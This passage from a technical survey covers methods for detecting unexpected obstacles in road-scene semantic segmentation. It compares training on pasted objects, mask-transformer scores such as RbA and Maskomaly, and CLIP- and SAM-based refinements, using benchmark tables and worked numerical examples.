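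PEBAL retrains only the final classification block, which has 1.3 million parameters, while entropy maximization retrains 137.1 million. Tian and colleagues report a loss of 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points in overlap on known classes. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Residual Pattern Learning for Pixel-wise Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation*, measured larger losses on the Cityscapes test set, 1.27 points for PEBAL and 0.95 for entropy maximization. They also point out that retraining can make the network mislabel pixels of rare classes, such as fence or sidewalk, as road, which these averages can hide.

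### DenseHybrid: a likelihood and a classifier

The simplest use of pasted objects would be a classifier that separates them from everything else. Its weakness is that it draws a boundary only around the anomalies it has seen. A likelihood model has the opposite weakness and can rate strange patches as typical. Grcić, Bevandić and Šegvić (2022), in *DenseHybrid*, combined the two in one score:

$$s = \ln P(\text{anomaly}) - \ln \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

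The second part treats the summed exponentials of the logits as an unnormalised likelihood, which is equivalent to PEBAL's energy. The missing normalising constant is the same for every pixel, so it does not affect their ranking. Training lowers the likelihood on pasted pixels, while the ordinary loss already raises it on normal ones.

| Invented pixel | $P$(anomaly) | Log-likelihood | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
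| Normal road | 0.01 | 7 | −11.6 |
| Tyre that resembles a pasted object | 0.60 | 7 | −7.5 |
| Mattress that resembles none of them | 0.05 | 3 | −6.0 |

Either part can raise the score on its own, but in practice the likelihood contributed most. On the FS Lost and Found validation images, the classifier alone reached an AP of 42.9, the likelihood alone 60.5 and the combination 63.8. The 3.3-point gain from adding the classifier to the likelihood is about the size of the variation between training checkpoints.

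Grcić and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network on street scenes with objects pasted in from ADE20k, another labelled image collection. The added branch takes 2.8 milliseconds per image. Accuracy on known classes barely changed on Cityscapes, but on the simulated StreetHazards scenes, overlap was 63.0%, compared with 65.0% for the same kind of network without anomaly training.

That comparison doesn't measure how much false alarms degrade the segmentation of known classes. Grcić and colleagues set the threshold to catch 95% of anomalous pixels in one simulated town, applied it in another and counted as errors all known-class pixels wrongly flagged as anomalous. DenseHybrid's overlap fell from 63.0% to 45.8%. With the maximum softmax score, overlap fell from 65.0% to 35.1%, so stand-in anomalies cut the drop by less than half. False alarms also increased with distance. On Lost and Found,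 DenseHybrid's FPR95 was 0.3% for obstacles 5 to 10 metres away and 6.3% at 45 to 50 metres.

### Residual pattern learning: a small module on a frozen network

Liu and colleagues avoided losing accuracy on known classes by leaving the segmentation network unchanged. They added a module of 30.9 million parameters that reads the network's intermediate features and produces a correction. The same final layer runs twice, once on the original features to produce the class labels and once on the corrected features to produce the anomaly score. Known-class accuracy therefore changes only if software later replaces some of the labels with "anomaly".

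During training, the module has to keep the corrected output close to the original on normal pixels. On pasted pixels the loss is $\max(-E, 0)$, so the tyre pixel with an energy of −7.0 has a loss of 7.0, and the module learns to push the energy up to zero. A pixel with logits −3, −7 and −8 has a loss of zero. This loss trains the network to give every class a low score, which an ordinary network never learns to do.

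A further training step makes anomalous feature vectors more similar to each other and less similar to normal ones. It uses each COCO object both in a street scene and in its original photograph, so that the module does not learn to associate anomalies with German cities. On Cityscapes validation images without anomalies, this step reduced false alarms at a fixed threshold from about 4,360 to 1,950 pixels per image, which is still 0.1% of the pixels.

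### The same recipe on different roads

Liu and colleagues compared the four methods on the hidden test sets, all with the same segmentation architecture. Each cell gives AP and FPR95:

| Method | RoadAnomaly21 | RoadObstacle21 | FS Lost and Found | FS Static |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy maximization | 85.5 / 15.0% | 85.1 / 0.8% | 30.0 / 35.1% | 86.6 / 8.6% |
| PEBAL | 49.1 / 40.8% | 5.0 / 12.7% | 44.2 / 7.6% | 92.4 / 1.7% |
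| DenseHybrid | 42.1 / 62.3% | 80.8 / 6.0% | 43.9 / 6.2% | 72.3 / 5.5% |
| Residual pattern learning | 83.5 / 11.7% | 85.9 / 0.6% | 54.0 / 2.3% | 96.0 / 0.5% |

PEBAL reached an AP of 5.0 on RoadObstacle21, below the 15.7 of the plain maximum softmax. Its training images all showed Cityscapes streets, and pasting new objects into them does not vary the road surface, so the model did not learn that gravel or wet leaves are normal.

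DenseHybrid's two published results on RoadAnomaly21 suggest how much this matters. Grcić and colleagues reached an AP of 78.0 and an FPR95 of 9.8% after adding normal street scenes from Vistas and WildDash 2, two more varied datasets. The version in the table, which Liu and colleagues list among methods without the extra training sets, has an AP of 42.1. The networks also differ, so the extra scenes may not account for the whole gap.

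*Generalize or Detect?* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2024) trains a network both to detect new objects and to handle domain shift. Its method, MultiShiftSeg, uses an image generator to vary the training scenes. The two aims conflict, because a network that learns to ignore every unfamiliar surface may also ignore an unexpected object such as a mattress. On RoadObstacle21, MultiShiftSeg reaches an AP of 95.3, the highest among the detectors that Mu and colleagues compare there, and an FPR95 of 0.07%. On RoadAnomaly21, it reaches an AP of 91.9 and an FPR95 of 4.9%. The detectors that Mu and colleagues compare use different base networks, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training for domain shift.

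### The texture objection

Mu and colleagues argue that training on pasted COCO objects can teach a network to flag unusual texture without learning where objects belong. A laptop pasted into a street scene differs from its surroundings in texture, so the network can do well in training on that cue alone. A traffic cone or a bin is familiar and harmless beside the road. In the lane, the same cone is a hazard, but its texture is no more unusual, so a detector that relies on texture would miss it.

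An experiment by Tian and colleagues fits this objection. They trained PEBAL on objects from about one randomly chosen COCO class at a time, including classes such as dining table or clock. AP on the FS Lost and Found validation images was 53.6, compared with 57.9 when they used three quarters of the classes. A network cannot learn what a lost pallet looks like from clocks, so it must have learned some general sign that a patch is foreign, which could be its texture or its cut edge. PEBAL does far better on FS Static, where the test objects are also pasted in, than on the real objects of FS Lost and Found, although the real objects are also smaller.

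### LARAD and Logic-6K

To remove the texture cue, Mu and colleagues built Logic-6K, a training set of more than 6,000 images, from Cityscapes alone:

1. They used the Cityscapes labels to collect objects that belong beside the road, such as those in its "static" category.
2. A program placed these objects at random positions on the road.
3. People removed images with floating objects or wrong perspective.

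The objects in Logic-6K match the scene in camera, lighting and texture, and only their position is wrong. The road inpainting method had already been trained on Cityscapes objects pasted onto the road. Because the objects in Logic-6K are also pasted, a network might still detect them by their edges.

LARAD, the detector that Mu and colleagues trained on this data, adds a small branch to a frozen mask transformer, a network that proposes whole regions. The frozen network first labels the scene and marks every image patch whose highest class score is below 0.9 as suspicious. A layer that links nearby patches then adds information about each patch's surroundings, so the scene's layout affects the decision. The new branch uses only the suspicious patches to draw anomaly masks.

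This design may miss confident errors. A tyre that the frozen network labels as road with a score of 0.976 does not count as suspicious, so the branch can use it only indirectly, through neighbouring patches. The restriction still raised AP slightly on the 60 images of RoadAnomaly, from 93.3 to 94.1.

| Test set | LARAD AP | LARAD FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| RoadAnomaly21 | 96.59 | 2.51% |
| RoadObstacle21 | 90.61 | 0.07% |
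| FS Lost and Found | 77.81 | 11.58% |
| FS Static | 97.97 | 0.04% |

The AP on RoadAnomaly21 is the highest in the comparison by Mu and colleagues, but only 0.26 points above that of UNO, which has a lower FPR95 (1.98%). On RoadObstacle21, six other detectors have a higher AP.

Mu and colleagues trained LARAD on pasted COCO objects alone and reached an AP of 89.4 on RoadAnomaly. Adding KITTI-AR, a set of more realistic road anomalies, raised it to 92.1, and adding Logic-6K raised it to 94.1. A gain of two points on 60 images is modest evidence. It also leaves the objection about the cone unresolved, because Mu and colleagues do not report results for RoadAnomaly's few cones separately from its animals and rocks, or any test limited to familiar objects in the wrong place.

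Mu and colleagues acknowledge that relying on layout makes LARAD weak on the very small obstacles in FS Lost and Found, but obstacle size probably doesn't fully explain its poor results there. The average obstacle covers about 0.10% of the image in RoadObstacle21 and 0.13% in the FS Lost and Found validation images, yet LARAD's FPR95 is more than 150 times higher on FS Lost and Found. RoadObstacle21 counts errors only on the road, whereas FS Lost and Found also counts false alarms on buildings and trees. The failures that Mu and colleagues show include a carriage and distant mountains that LARAD flagged as anomalies.

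### Do the training objects overlap with the test objects?

If a network trains on pasted cows and the test images show cows, the test no longer measures how it handles unknown objects. Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk state that their network had seen none of the test objects because the training and test datasets are separate, but the network had seen other objects of the same kinds. Their filter removes only images with Cityscapes classes, and COCO includes cows, cats, sofas and television sets, which are also pasted into the FS Static images. They mention that the cats in the training data resemble the dogs in the test data.

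The later benchmarks have the same problem, since they also contain kinds of objects that COCO labels. COCO's classes include elephants and horses, which appear in RoadAnomaly21, and teddy bears, and Chan and colleagues placed stuffed toys on the road for RoadObstacle21. Tian and colleagues excluded COCO images that contained the kinds of objects in their test sets, but Liu and colleagues describe filtering out only Cityscapes classes.

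The most direct test of whether overlap raises scores comes from object detection, where a program draws a box around each object. Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, used an image generator to paint unusual objects into street scenes, drawing on a list of 90 kinds that ChatGPT had suggested. Twenty of these kinds also occur in the test sets. They trained one detector on the full list, again without those 20, and again without 20 kinds that occur in no test set. The scores are average precision for boxes, which is stricter than pixel AP and not comparable with it:

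| Training objects | RoadObstacle21 | RoadAnomaly21 | Lost and Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 90 kinds | 48.7 | 26.0 | 32.0 |
| Without the 20 overlapping kinds | 47.2 | 25.8 | 30.5 |
| Without 20 other kinds | 48.3 | 25.9 | 31.5 |

Removing the overlapping kinds lowered the first detector's score by at most 1.5 points, and by at most about one point more than removing the others did. A second detector lost 3.6 points on Lost and Found without the overlapping kinds and 4.1 without the others, so variety seems to matter more than overlap. The test has a gap, though, because Ilyas and colleagues started the first detector from weights trained on COCO, so it had already learned to find cows and dogs before they removed anything.

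### Results with and without stand-in anomalies

The fairest comparisons keep the network and the score the same and change only the training:

| Test set and score | Before (AP / FPR95) | After (AP / FPR95) |
|---|---|---|
| Lost and Found, entropy | 46 / 35% | 76 / 9% |
| Lost and Found, energy (PEBAL) | 66.4 / 15.7% | 78.3 / 0.8% |
| RoadAnomaly, energy (PEBAL) | 19.5 / 70.2% | 45.1 / 44.6% |

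The void regions of Cityscapes work badly as stand-in anomalies, which Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk attribute to the regions' lack of variety. In the SegmentMeIfYouCan comparison, a classifier trained on them reached an AP of 10.4 on RoadObstacle21, lower than the maximum softmax, which needs no stand-in anomalies.

A small amount of stand-in data may be enough. When Ilyas and colleagues put painted objects into a quarter of their prepared images, box precision on RoadObstacle21 rose from 12.0 to 46.4, while precision on known classes fell only from 40.4 to 40.0. Using all of the prepared images raised RoadObstacle21 to 48.7 but lowered known classes to 38.7. Bicycles lost 3.5 points and cars 1.2, because bicycles are rarer in the training data and the generator had painted over some of them. Using all of the images may therefore make a car slightly better at finding debris but worse at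 finding cyclists.

Better base networks have since narrowed the advantage of training with stand-in anomalies. Yan and Elger describe Maskomaly as a way to detect anomalies with an already trained mask transformer, without retraining or stand-in data. Its AP on RoadAnomaly21 is 93.35, about eight points above entropy maximization on an older network and three below LARAD. However, it relies on four region proposals that its developers picked because they respond to anomalies, and picking them presumably required some anomalous images.

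## Scoring whole regions with mask transformers and large pretrained models

Most of the detectors described so far score each pixel separately, which tends to produce speckled anomaly maps and thin false detections along the edges of ordinary objects. A mask transformer proposes whole regions and classifies each one. An unexpected object can then stand out because no region with a known class covers it. Some teams also add a large model pretrained on internet images, which outlines suspicious objects or checks whether they are familiar.

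Scoring whole regions removes many small false alarms, but it can turn a partial miss into a complete one. If the network extends its road region over a tyre, the whole tyre disappears from the anomaly map.

### What Mask2Former outputs

Most region-based detectors build on Mask2Former, a segmentation network from 2022. It processes an image as follows:

1. A backbone extracts features at several resolutions.
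2. A pixel decoder combines them into one feature vector for each small block of pixels.
3. A transformer decoder starts from a fixed set of learned vectors called queries, usually 100, and updates each query with information from the image.
4. One output layer gives each query a probability for every known class and for an extra class, "no object".
5. Another part of the network compares each query with the feature vector of every pixel. The result is a soft mask with values between 0 and 1, which indicate how strongly each pixel belongs to that query's region.

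During training, an algorithm pairs each class present in the image with the query that fits it best. The remaining queries learn to output "no object".

To label a pixel $x$, the network multiplies each query's class probabilities $p_n(k)$ by its mask value $m_n(x)$ and adds up the results:

$$S_k(x) = \sum_{n=1}^{N} p_n(k)\, m_n(x)$$

The sum leaves out "no object", and the pixel gets the class with the highest score $S_k$.

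In an invented example, a network has two queries and two known classes. Query A assigns a probability of 0.95 to road, 0.02 to car and 0.03 to "no object". Query B assigns 0.01 to road, 0.90 to car and 0.09 to "no object". The three pixels below show asphalt, a car door and a lost tyre that lies outside both masks.

| Pixel | Mask A | Mask B | Road score | Car score | 1 − highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
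| Asphalt | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Car door | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.04 | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| Tyre | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.95 |

An ordinary segmentation network has to divide a probability of 1 among the known classes at every pixel. In a mask transformer, each mask value is independent of the others, so all the class scores can be close to zero at a pixel on an unexpected object, such as a tyre. If the highest score is 0.05 for "road", the network still labels the pixel "road", but the low score shows that the pixel doesn't fit any known class well.

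The independence of the masks seems to matter. Rai and colleagues tested several ways of combining the class scores and masks of their detector, Mask2Anomaly. With softmax on the class scores and independent values between 0 and 1 for the masks, AP averaged 85.6 over five datasets. It fell to 21.1 when they applied softmax to the masks as well. This may be because a softmax across queries would again force every pixel into some region.

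### RbA: a pixel that every known class rejects

Nayal, Yavuz and colleagues (2022) found in *RbA* that queries specialise, with a single query making most of the confident predictions for each known class. They tested a network trained on Cityscapes on the validation images of BDD100K, a US driving dataset, and counted how often each query predicted each class with high confidence.

They then tested whether these queries depend on each other by switching off all queries except the one for a given class. On Cityscapes, the overlap between predicted and true regions stayed about the same for most classes and fell only for rare ones, such as train, truck and bus. Each query therefore behaves much like a separate yes-or-no classifier for its class, and all of them should reject an unknown object.

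RbA, short for "rejected by all", turns this into an anomaly score:

$$\text{RbA}(x) = -\sum_{k} \tanh\big(S_k(x)\big)$$

The tanh function keeps each term between 0 and 1. In the example, asphalt scores −0.76, the car door −0.74 and the tyre −0.08, so the tyre has by far the highest anomaly score.

RbA works on a network that has never seen a stand-in anomaly, but Nayal, Yavuz and colleagues also fine-tuned it with pasted COCO objects. The extra loss for a pasted pixel is

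$$\Big(\max\big(0,\ 5 + \sum_k \tanh S_k(x)\big)\Big)^2$$

which shrinks as the class scores fall. They used only 300 COCO images and retrained 0.21% of the network's parameters, in the layers that produce the classes and masks. Retraining the whole network raised AP on the FS Lost and Found validation images from 70.8 to 73.9, but lowered it on RoadAnomaly from 85.4 to 76.0 and cost 1.4 percentage points of overlap on known classes.

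Their most useful comparison applies different scores to the same Mask2Former network. The maximum logit is here the highest class score $S_k$:

| Score | Overlap on known classes | RoadAnomaly (AP / FPR95) | FS Lost and Found validation (AP / FPR95) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit, no fine-tuning | 82.3% | 77.3 / 16.9% | 58.5 / 22.1% |
| RbA, no fine-tuning | 82.3% | 78.5 / 11.8% | 61.0 / 10.6% |
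| PEBAL | 75.3% | 79.0 / 7.2% | 62.7 / 25.6% |
| DenseHybrid | 80.3% | 78.6 / 12.3% | 36.9 / 21.1% |
| RbA, fine-tuned | 82.2% | 85.4 / 6.9% | 70.8 / 6.3% |

On RoadAnomaly, much of the improvement comes from the network. PEBAL's AP was about 45 with its original network, while the plain maximum logit reaches 77 on Mask2Former. On the small obstacles of FS Lost and Found, Mask2Former did not help the older methods. PEBAL's AP stayed about the same and its FPR95 rose from 6.6% to 25.6%, while DenseHybrid lost 27 points of AP. Nayal, Yavuz and colleagues adapted both methods to Mask2Former themselves, so better settings might narrow the gap.

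The backbone matters just as much. Without fine-tuning, RbA's AP on RoadAnomaly was 78.5 with Swin-B, a transformer, but 38.1 with ResNet-101, an older convolutional network. A mask transformer's result is therefore hard to interpret without knowing its backbone.

### Boundaries between known classes

A pixel on the border between a car and the road lies partly in both masks. If both mask values are 0.5, the two queries in the example produce a road score of 0.48 and a car score of 0.46:

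| Pixel | 1 − highest score | RbA |
|---|---|---|
| Asphalt | 0.07 | −0.76 |
| Border between road and car | 0.52 | −0.88 |
| Tyre outside both masks | 0.95 | −0.08 |

A detector that uses only the highest score gives the border an anomaly score of 0.52, about halfway between asphalt and tyre. RbA adds the two moderate scores, so the border gets an even lower anomaly score than asphalt. When Nayal, Yavuz and colleagues grouped real pixels by their class scores, they likewise found that border pixels had moderate scores from two classes, while true anomalies had almost none from any class. This fits the comparison on FS Lost and Found, where replacing the maximum logit with RbA halved FPR95 but raised AP by only 2.4 points.

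Region masks also have narrower uncertain borders. *Maskomaly* (Ackermann and Sakaridis, 2023) examined the masks that Mask2Former confidently assigned to a class on RoadAnomaly. About 93% of the mask values were 0.1 or lower, and 80% of the rest were 0.9 or higher. Only about 1.4% of the values fell in between, where a pixel could trigger a false alarm because its region is unclear.

### When a known-class mask covers the unknown object

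The same sharp masks can hide an obstacle when the network draws one over it. Suppose query A extends its road mask over the tyre, with a mask value of 0.96 there instead of 0.05. The tyre's road score rises to 0.91 and its RbA score falls to −0.78, almost the same as the asphalt's. No threshold on the class scores can then reliably separate the tyre from the road.

This happens often with small debris. Ackermann and Sakaridis found that more than half of the anomalous pixels in FS Lost and Found belong to a known-class mask. They assigned each pixel to the mask with the highest value, even if that value was low, so not all of these assignments are confident errors. More than 90% of the normal pixels also belong to known-class masks, as they should.

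Nayal, Yavuz and colleagues show that RbA misses some larger objects because they resemble a known class. The network partly labels tractors and boats as ordinary vehicles and labels some distant animals as pedestrians. It also labels a toy car on the road as a car with high confidence. That label is arguably correct, but a small car in an image may be a nearby toy or a distant real car, and the software needs depth or scale to tell them apart.

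These mistakes affect whole objects, whereas with pixel scores a few scattered pixels of the tyre might still exceed the threshold. Ackermann and Sakaridis note that when regions are scored, a slightly lower threshold can flag an entire region at once, which makes the precision-recall curve less smooth.

### Mask2Anomaly: attention to the background

In Mask2Former, a query at each decoder layer draws information only from pixels where its mask at the previous layer was at least 0.5. This speeds up training, but Rai, Cermelli and colleagues (2023), in *Mask2Anomaly*, argue that it makes the network miss anomalies in the background outside the current masks. Their global masked attention adds a second term that draws information only from pixels below 0.5. Each term has its own softmax, so the background can't outweigh the masked region, and the layer adds the two results.

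The second change concerns training on pasted COCO objects. The anomaly score is $f = 1 - \max_k S_k$, and the loss aims for a score of 0 on normal pixels and at least 0.75 on pasted ones:

$$L = \begin{cases} \tfrac{1}{2} f^2 & \text{on normal pixels} \\ \tfrac{1}{2} \max(0,\ 0.75 - f)^2 & \text{on pasted pixels} \end{cases}$$

A pasted tyre with a score of 0.09 has a loss of 0.22, and one with a score of 0.8 has a loss of zero. (The paper prints $-\max_k S_k$ in place of $f$. Taken literally, this would push normal pixels away from their correct classes, contradicting the paper's explanation.) On the FS Lost and Found validation images, training with this loss produced an AP of 69.4 and an FPR95 of 9.5%. Training with binary cross-entropy, an ordinary loss for separating two classes, produced an AP of 63.2 and an FPR95 of 71.6%.

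A refinement step then uses the distinction between countable objects ("things"), such as cars, and shapeless areas ("stuff"), such as sky and vegetation. Rai and colleagues assume that unexpected objects are things and usually lie on the road, so they set the anomaly score to zero wherever the network confidently finds stuff other than road. This removes many false alarms on buildings and trees, but it can also delete a correct detection, for example if the network labels a deer at the roadside as vegetation.

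Mask2Anomaly has an AP of 88.7 and an FPR95 of 14.6% on RoadAnomaly21, and 93.3 and 0.2% on RoadObstacle21. Its AP on the hidden FS Lost and Found test images is only 46.0. Rai and colleagues show that it misses tiny anomalies and flags a pothole, which the benchmark counts as an error although a car might have good reason to slow down for it.

Mask2Anomaly seems less sensitive than DenseHybrid to the choice of pasted objects. When Rai and colleagues trained each detector on two random sets of 300 COCO images, the standard deviation of AP, averaged over four datasets, was 1.6 points for Mask2Anomaly and 5.5 for DenseHybrid. Two sets give only a rough estimate of this variation.

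Average overlap on known classes was 78.8%, slightly higher than the 77.4% of Mask2Former with the same kind of backbone. Overlap rose from 58.7% to 79.6% for trucks. It fell from 69.3% to 62.7% for riders and from 80.0% to 77.1% for bicycles, although cyclists are among the road users for whom a wrong outline matters most.

### EAM, UNO and Prior2Former

According to *Multi-modality Anomaly Segmentation on the Road* (2025), EAM (2023) calculates uncertainty for whole masks instead of single pixels and trains on stand-in anomalies (negative data). A pixel's score combines the uncertainty of the masks that cover it. Ackermann and Sakaridis list an AP of 76.3 and an FPR95 of 93.9% on RoadAnomaly21 without the stand-in anomalies, and 93.8 and 4.1% with them. An FPR95 above 90% suggests that more than 5% of the anomalous pixels looked as normal as almost anything else in the images, as happens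 when known-class masks cover whole animals or vehicles.

UNO (2024) addresses a weakness of scores that rely only on low confidence. A network may have low confidence on an unusual but harmless surface, and high confidence that a pasted object is not a known class. UNO therefore adds an extra class for each mask, which the network learns from pasted objects. Its anomaly score is the probability of this class, called negative objectness, plus the uncertainty about the known classes. An object can then score high because it resembles the pasted objects or because it resembles none of the known classes.

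Mu and colleagues list an AP of 96.3 and an FPR95 of 2.0% for UNO on RoadAnomaly21, and 93.2 and 0.2% on RoadObstacle21. On FS Lost and Found, they list 74.8 and 2.7% for UNO, compared with 46.0 and 4.4% for Mask2Anomaly. These comparisons do not separate the effect of the learned class from the effects of the backbone and training data.

Prior2Former (2025) needs no anomaly data, either pasted objects or void regions. It predicts a Beta distribution for each mask value instead of a single number. Such a distribution has two parameters, $a$ and $b$, which represent the evidence that a pixel belongs to the region and the evidence that it doesn't. Two pixels can have the same average mask value of 0.5 for different reasons:

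| Pixel (invented values) | $a$ | $b$ | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Border between two known objects | 50 | 50 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Unfamiliar object | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.29 |

The spread is small at the border because the network has plenty of evidence for both classes, and large on the unfamiliar object because it has little evidence for any class. The weak point is the assumption that unfamiliar objects produce little evidence, which training on normal scenes encourages only indirectly. A tyre with features similar to asphalt's could still produce strong evidence for road.

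### Maskomaly: masks to reject and masks to accept

Maskomaly changes only how the output of a trained Mask2Former network is processed. Ackermann and Sakaridis noticed that some queries outlined unknown objects without being trained to. The normal labelling step discards these queries' masks because their most likely class is "no object".

Maskomaly computes two scores. The rejection score is high where no known-class mask covers a pixel:

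$$o_{\text{reject}}(x) = \min_{n \in I}\big(1 - m_n(x)\, \max_k p_n(k)\big)$$

where $I$ is the set of queries with a known class. The acceptance score is high where one of the anomaly-finding queries, the set $A$, has a strong mask:

$$o_{\text{accept}}(x) = \max_{n \in A}\big(m_n(x)\, p_n(\text{no object})\big)$$

The final score is $0.6\, o_{\text{reject}} + 0.4\, o_{\text{accept}}$.

Suppose the earlier example also has a query C in set $A$, with a "no object" probability of 0.90 and a mask value of 0.80 on the tyre and 0.02 on asphalt. The final scores are:

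| Pixel | Rejection | Acceptance | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asphalt | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Tyre outside the known-class masks | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Tyre that the road mask covers | 0.09 | 0.72 | 0.34 |

With the acceptance score, the covered tyre still scores above asphalt if a query like C outlines it, but a threshold of 0.5 would miss it.

A further rule sets the score to nearly zero wherever two known-class masks both exceed 0.1, which removes false alarms along borders. It could also erase a small object at the kerb if the road and sidewalk masks both extend slightly over it. Ackermann and Sakaridis tested the parts separately on RoadAnomaly:

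| Version | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple baseline: each pixel's strongest mask only | 18.6 | 54.4% |
| Acceptance only | 46.0 | 26.3% |
| Rejection only | 45.3 | 19.3% |
| Rejection and border rule | 45.5 | 15.7% |
| Acceptance, rejection and border rule | 63.2 | 14.8% |
| All of these, with ground queries always in $I$ | 70.9 | 11.9% |

The last row adds queries that respond to ambiguous ground, and the detector always treats their masks as familiar. On RoadAnomaly21, the complete version reached an AP of 93.4, compared with 58.4 for rejection and the border rule alone.

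Much of this improvement depends on selecting the right queries, which takes labelled images. Ackermann and Sakaridis chose the anomaly queries by measuring how well each mask overlapped the anomalies in the SegmentMeIfYouCan validation set, whose anomaly part has ten images. They chose the ground queries on the same set. Maskomaly needs no training on anomalies, but it does use some examples of them. Using only the best query would have raised AP on RoadAnomaly from 70.9 to 80.8. They also found masks that outline anomalies in several other backbones, but the useful queries have to be identified again for each network.

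Maskomaly is less sensitive to the choice of threshold than some detectors with a higher AP. On RoadAnomaly, its F1 stays above 60% over two thirds of the range of possible thresholds, compared with a quarter for entropy maximization, which has a higher AP of 79.7. An engineer who has to fix a threshold before the car is driven might therefore reasonably prefer Maskomaly.

Results on RoadAnomaly21 for detectors built on Mask2Former vary widely:

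| Detector | Stand-in anomalies in training | AP | FPR95 | Component F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAM | no | 76.3 | 93.9% | – |
| RbA | no | 86.1 | 15.9% | 42.0 |
| Maskomaly | no | 93.4 | 6.9% | 49.9 |
| Mask2Anomaly | yes | 88.7 | 14.6% | 47.2 |
| RbA | yes | 90.9 | 11.6% | 46.8 |
| EAM | yes | 93.8 | 4.1% | 60.9 |
| UNO | yes | 96.3 | 2.0% | – |

Mask2Anomaly uses a ResNet-50 backbone, RbA uses Swin-B and Maskomaly uses the larger Swin-L, so part of Maskomaly's lead over RbA may come from its backbone. Published numbers for the same method can also differ. Ackermann and Sakaridis list an AP of 94.5 for RbA with stand-in anomalies, 3.6 points more than the RbA paper reports.

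### Box prompts for Segment Anything and open-vocabulary detection

Segment Anything (SAM) is a large network that outlines an object when given a point or a box in the image. It doesn't need to know the object's class, so it is useful for unknown objects. Mu and colleagues describe S2M (2024), which uses an ordinary anomaly detector to score every pixel, turns the high-scoring areas into boxes, and has SAM outline the object in each box.

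Prompting SAM with boxes could help most when a detector finds only part of an object. If the detector flags only the top fifth of a tyre, a box around that patch may be enough for SAM to outline the whole tyre. But SAM can also turn a few wrongly flagged pixels into a complete false object, and it cannot recover a tyre that has no box.

OoDDINO (2025) adds an open-vocabulary detector, Grounding DINO, which draws boxes around objects that match a text description and so isn't limited to a fixed list of classes. Mu and colleagues describe it as detecting everything first and then suppressing what is familiar. On RoadObstacle21, it has an AP of 94.5 and an FPR95 of 0.05%, the lowest in their comparison. On RoadAnomaly21, its AP is 85.6 and its FPR95 is 7.7%, well behind UNO, which uses no such detector. Detecting an object is easier when it stands alone on an otherwise empty road, which may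 explain the difference.

The published results for OoDDINO also differ. On RoadAnomaly, Mu and colleagues list an AP of 87.1, while Nayal, Salloum and colleagues list 95.2. The gap may arise because OoDDINO refines the output of another detector, so its score depends on which detector it starts from.

### Matching image patches with text

CLIP is a network trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. It converts images and texts into vectors and places an image close to a text that describes it, so software can compare a patch of road with phrases such as "a car" or "an unexpected object". VL4AD (2024) uses this comparison to find anomalous pixels, and *Multi-modality Anomaly Segmentation on the Road* adds MaskCLIP, a related model, to a mask transformer for road scenes.

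In the method that Yan and Elger published in 2026, CLIP checks only a few suspicious patches:

1. Mask2Former processes the image, and Maskomaly's rejection and acceptance scores produce a first anomaly map.
2. The method takes the mask of one query, the 20th, which consistently marks the road in their network, and keeps the pixels with a value above 0.5.
3. It traces the outline of this area and fills it in to obtain a road polygon. Parts of the polygon that the road mask leaves out are possible obstacles.
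4. It cuts out each gap as an image patch, and CLIP compares the patch with 19 phrases for the known classes, such as "a photo of a normal car on the road".
5. If one of these phrases gets a probability above 0.8, the method treats the patch as familiar and gives it a score of 0.05. Otherwise the patch gets 0.99, which overwrites the first anomaly map.

Yan and Elger also tested extra phrases such as "an unexpected object on the road". Without them, the softmax divides all the probability among the 19 known classes, the same restriction that causes the original problem. Suppose the three best matches for a tyre have scaled similarities of 25 for car, 22 for pole and 21 for person, with the rest negligible. Softmax gives car a probability of 0.94, and the method discards the tyre. Adding "an unexpected object on the road" with a similarity of 25.5 lowers the probability of car to 0.37, and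 the method keeps the tyre.

| Validation set | Maskomaly, as Yan and Elger reproduced it (AP / FPR95) | Road polygon and CLIP (AP / FPR95) | With extra phrases (AP / FPR95) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FS Lost and Found | 17.2 / 35.7% | 67.4 / 11.2% | 75.0 / 11.2% |
| FS Static | 53.1 / 40.9% | 65.4 / 31.6% | 65.4 / 31.6% |
| RoadObstacle21 | 88.5 / 2.8% | 93.2 / 0.4% | 93.2 / 0.4% |
| RoadAnomaly21 | 94.1 / 2.8% | 92.8 / 2.9% | 92.9 / 2.9% |
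| RoadAnomaly | 73.2 / 28.9% | 75.3 / 28.9% | 75.6 / 28.9% |

The gain is largest for small objects on the road, where Maskomaly is weakest. A hole in the road mask clearly shows where these objects are, even if the anomaly queries do not respond to them. The gain is small for large animals and vehicles, probably because Maskomaly already finds most of them.

The comparison has some weaknesses. The validation sets for RoadObstacle21 and RoadAnomaly21 are very small. On FS Static, Ackermann and Sakaridis reported an AP of 69.5 and an FPR95 of 14.4% for Maskomaly, better than the new method's result. The improvement there therefore depends on a weaker reproduction of the baseline. Yan and Elger also tested only the complete pipeline, with and without the extra phrases, so their results don't show how much the polygon contributes without CLIP.

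The method can find an obstacle only where the road mask has a gap. If the road query covers a tyre, step 3 produces no patch for CLIP to check. An object at the edge of the road may also fall outside the polygon, because it indents the mask's outline instead of leaving a hole inside it.

Mu and colleagues extend their objection about misplaced objects to text matching, which can identify a traffic cone but cannot determine whether the cone belongs in the lane.

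### Clustering features without any training

The clustering method of Nayal, Salloum and colleagues uses no text or box prompts. It sorts each image's features from InternImage, a large pretrained network, into five groups because most street images contain four or five kinds of content, which leaves one group for anything unexpected.

This choice favours large objects. In an image of 1280 by 720 pixels, the road might form a group of 300,000 pixels. A 500-pixel box in that group would make up less than 0.2% of its pixels, far below the 30% of low-logit pixels that the method requires to flag a group. More groups could separate the box from the road, but Nayal, Salloum and colleagues observed that unknown objects may then split into several groups. They found that larger objects remained detectable with four, five or six groups.

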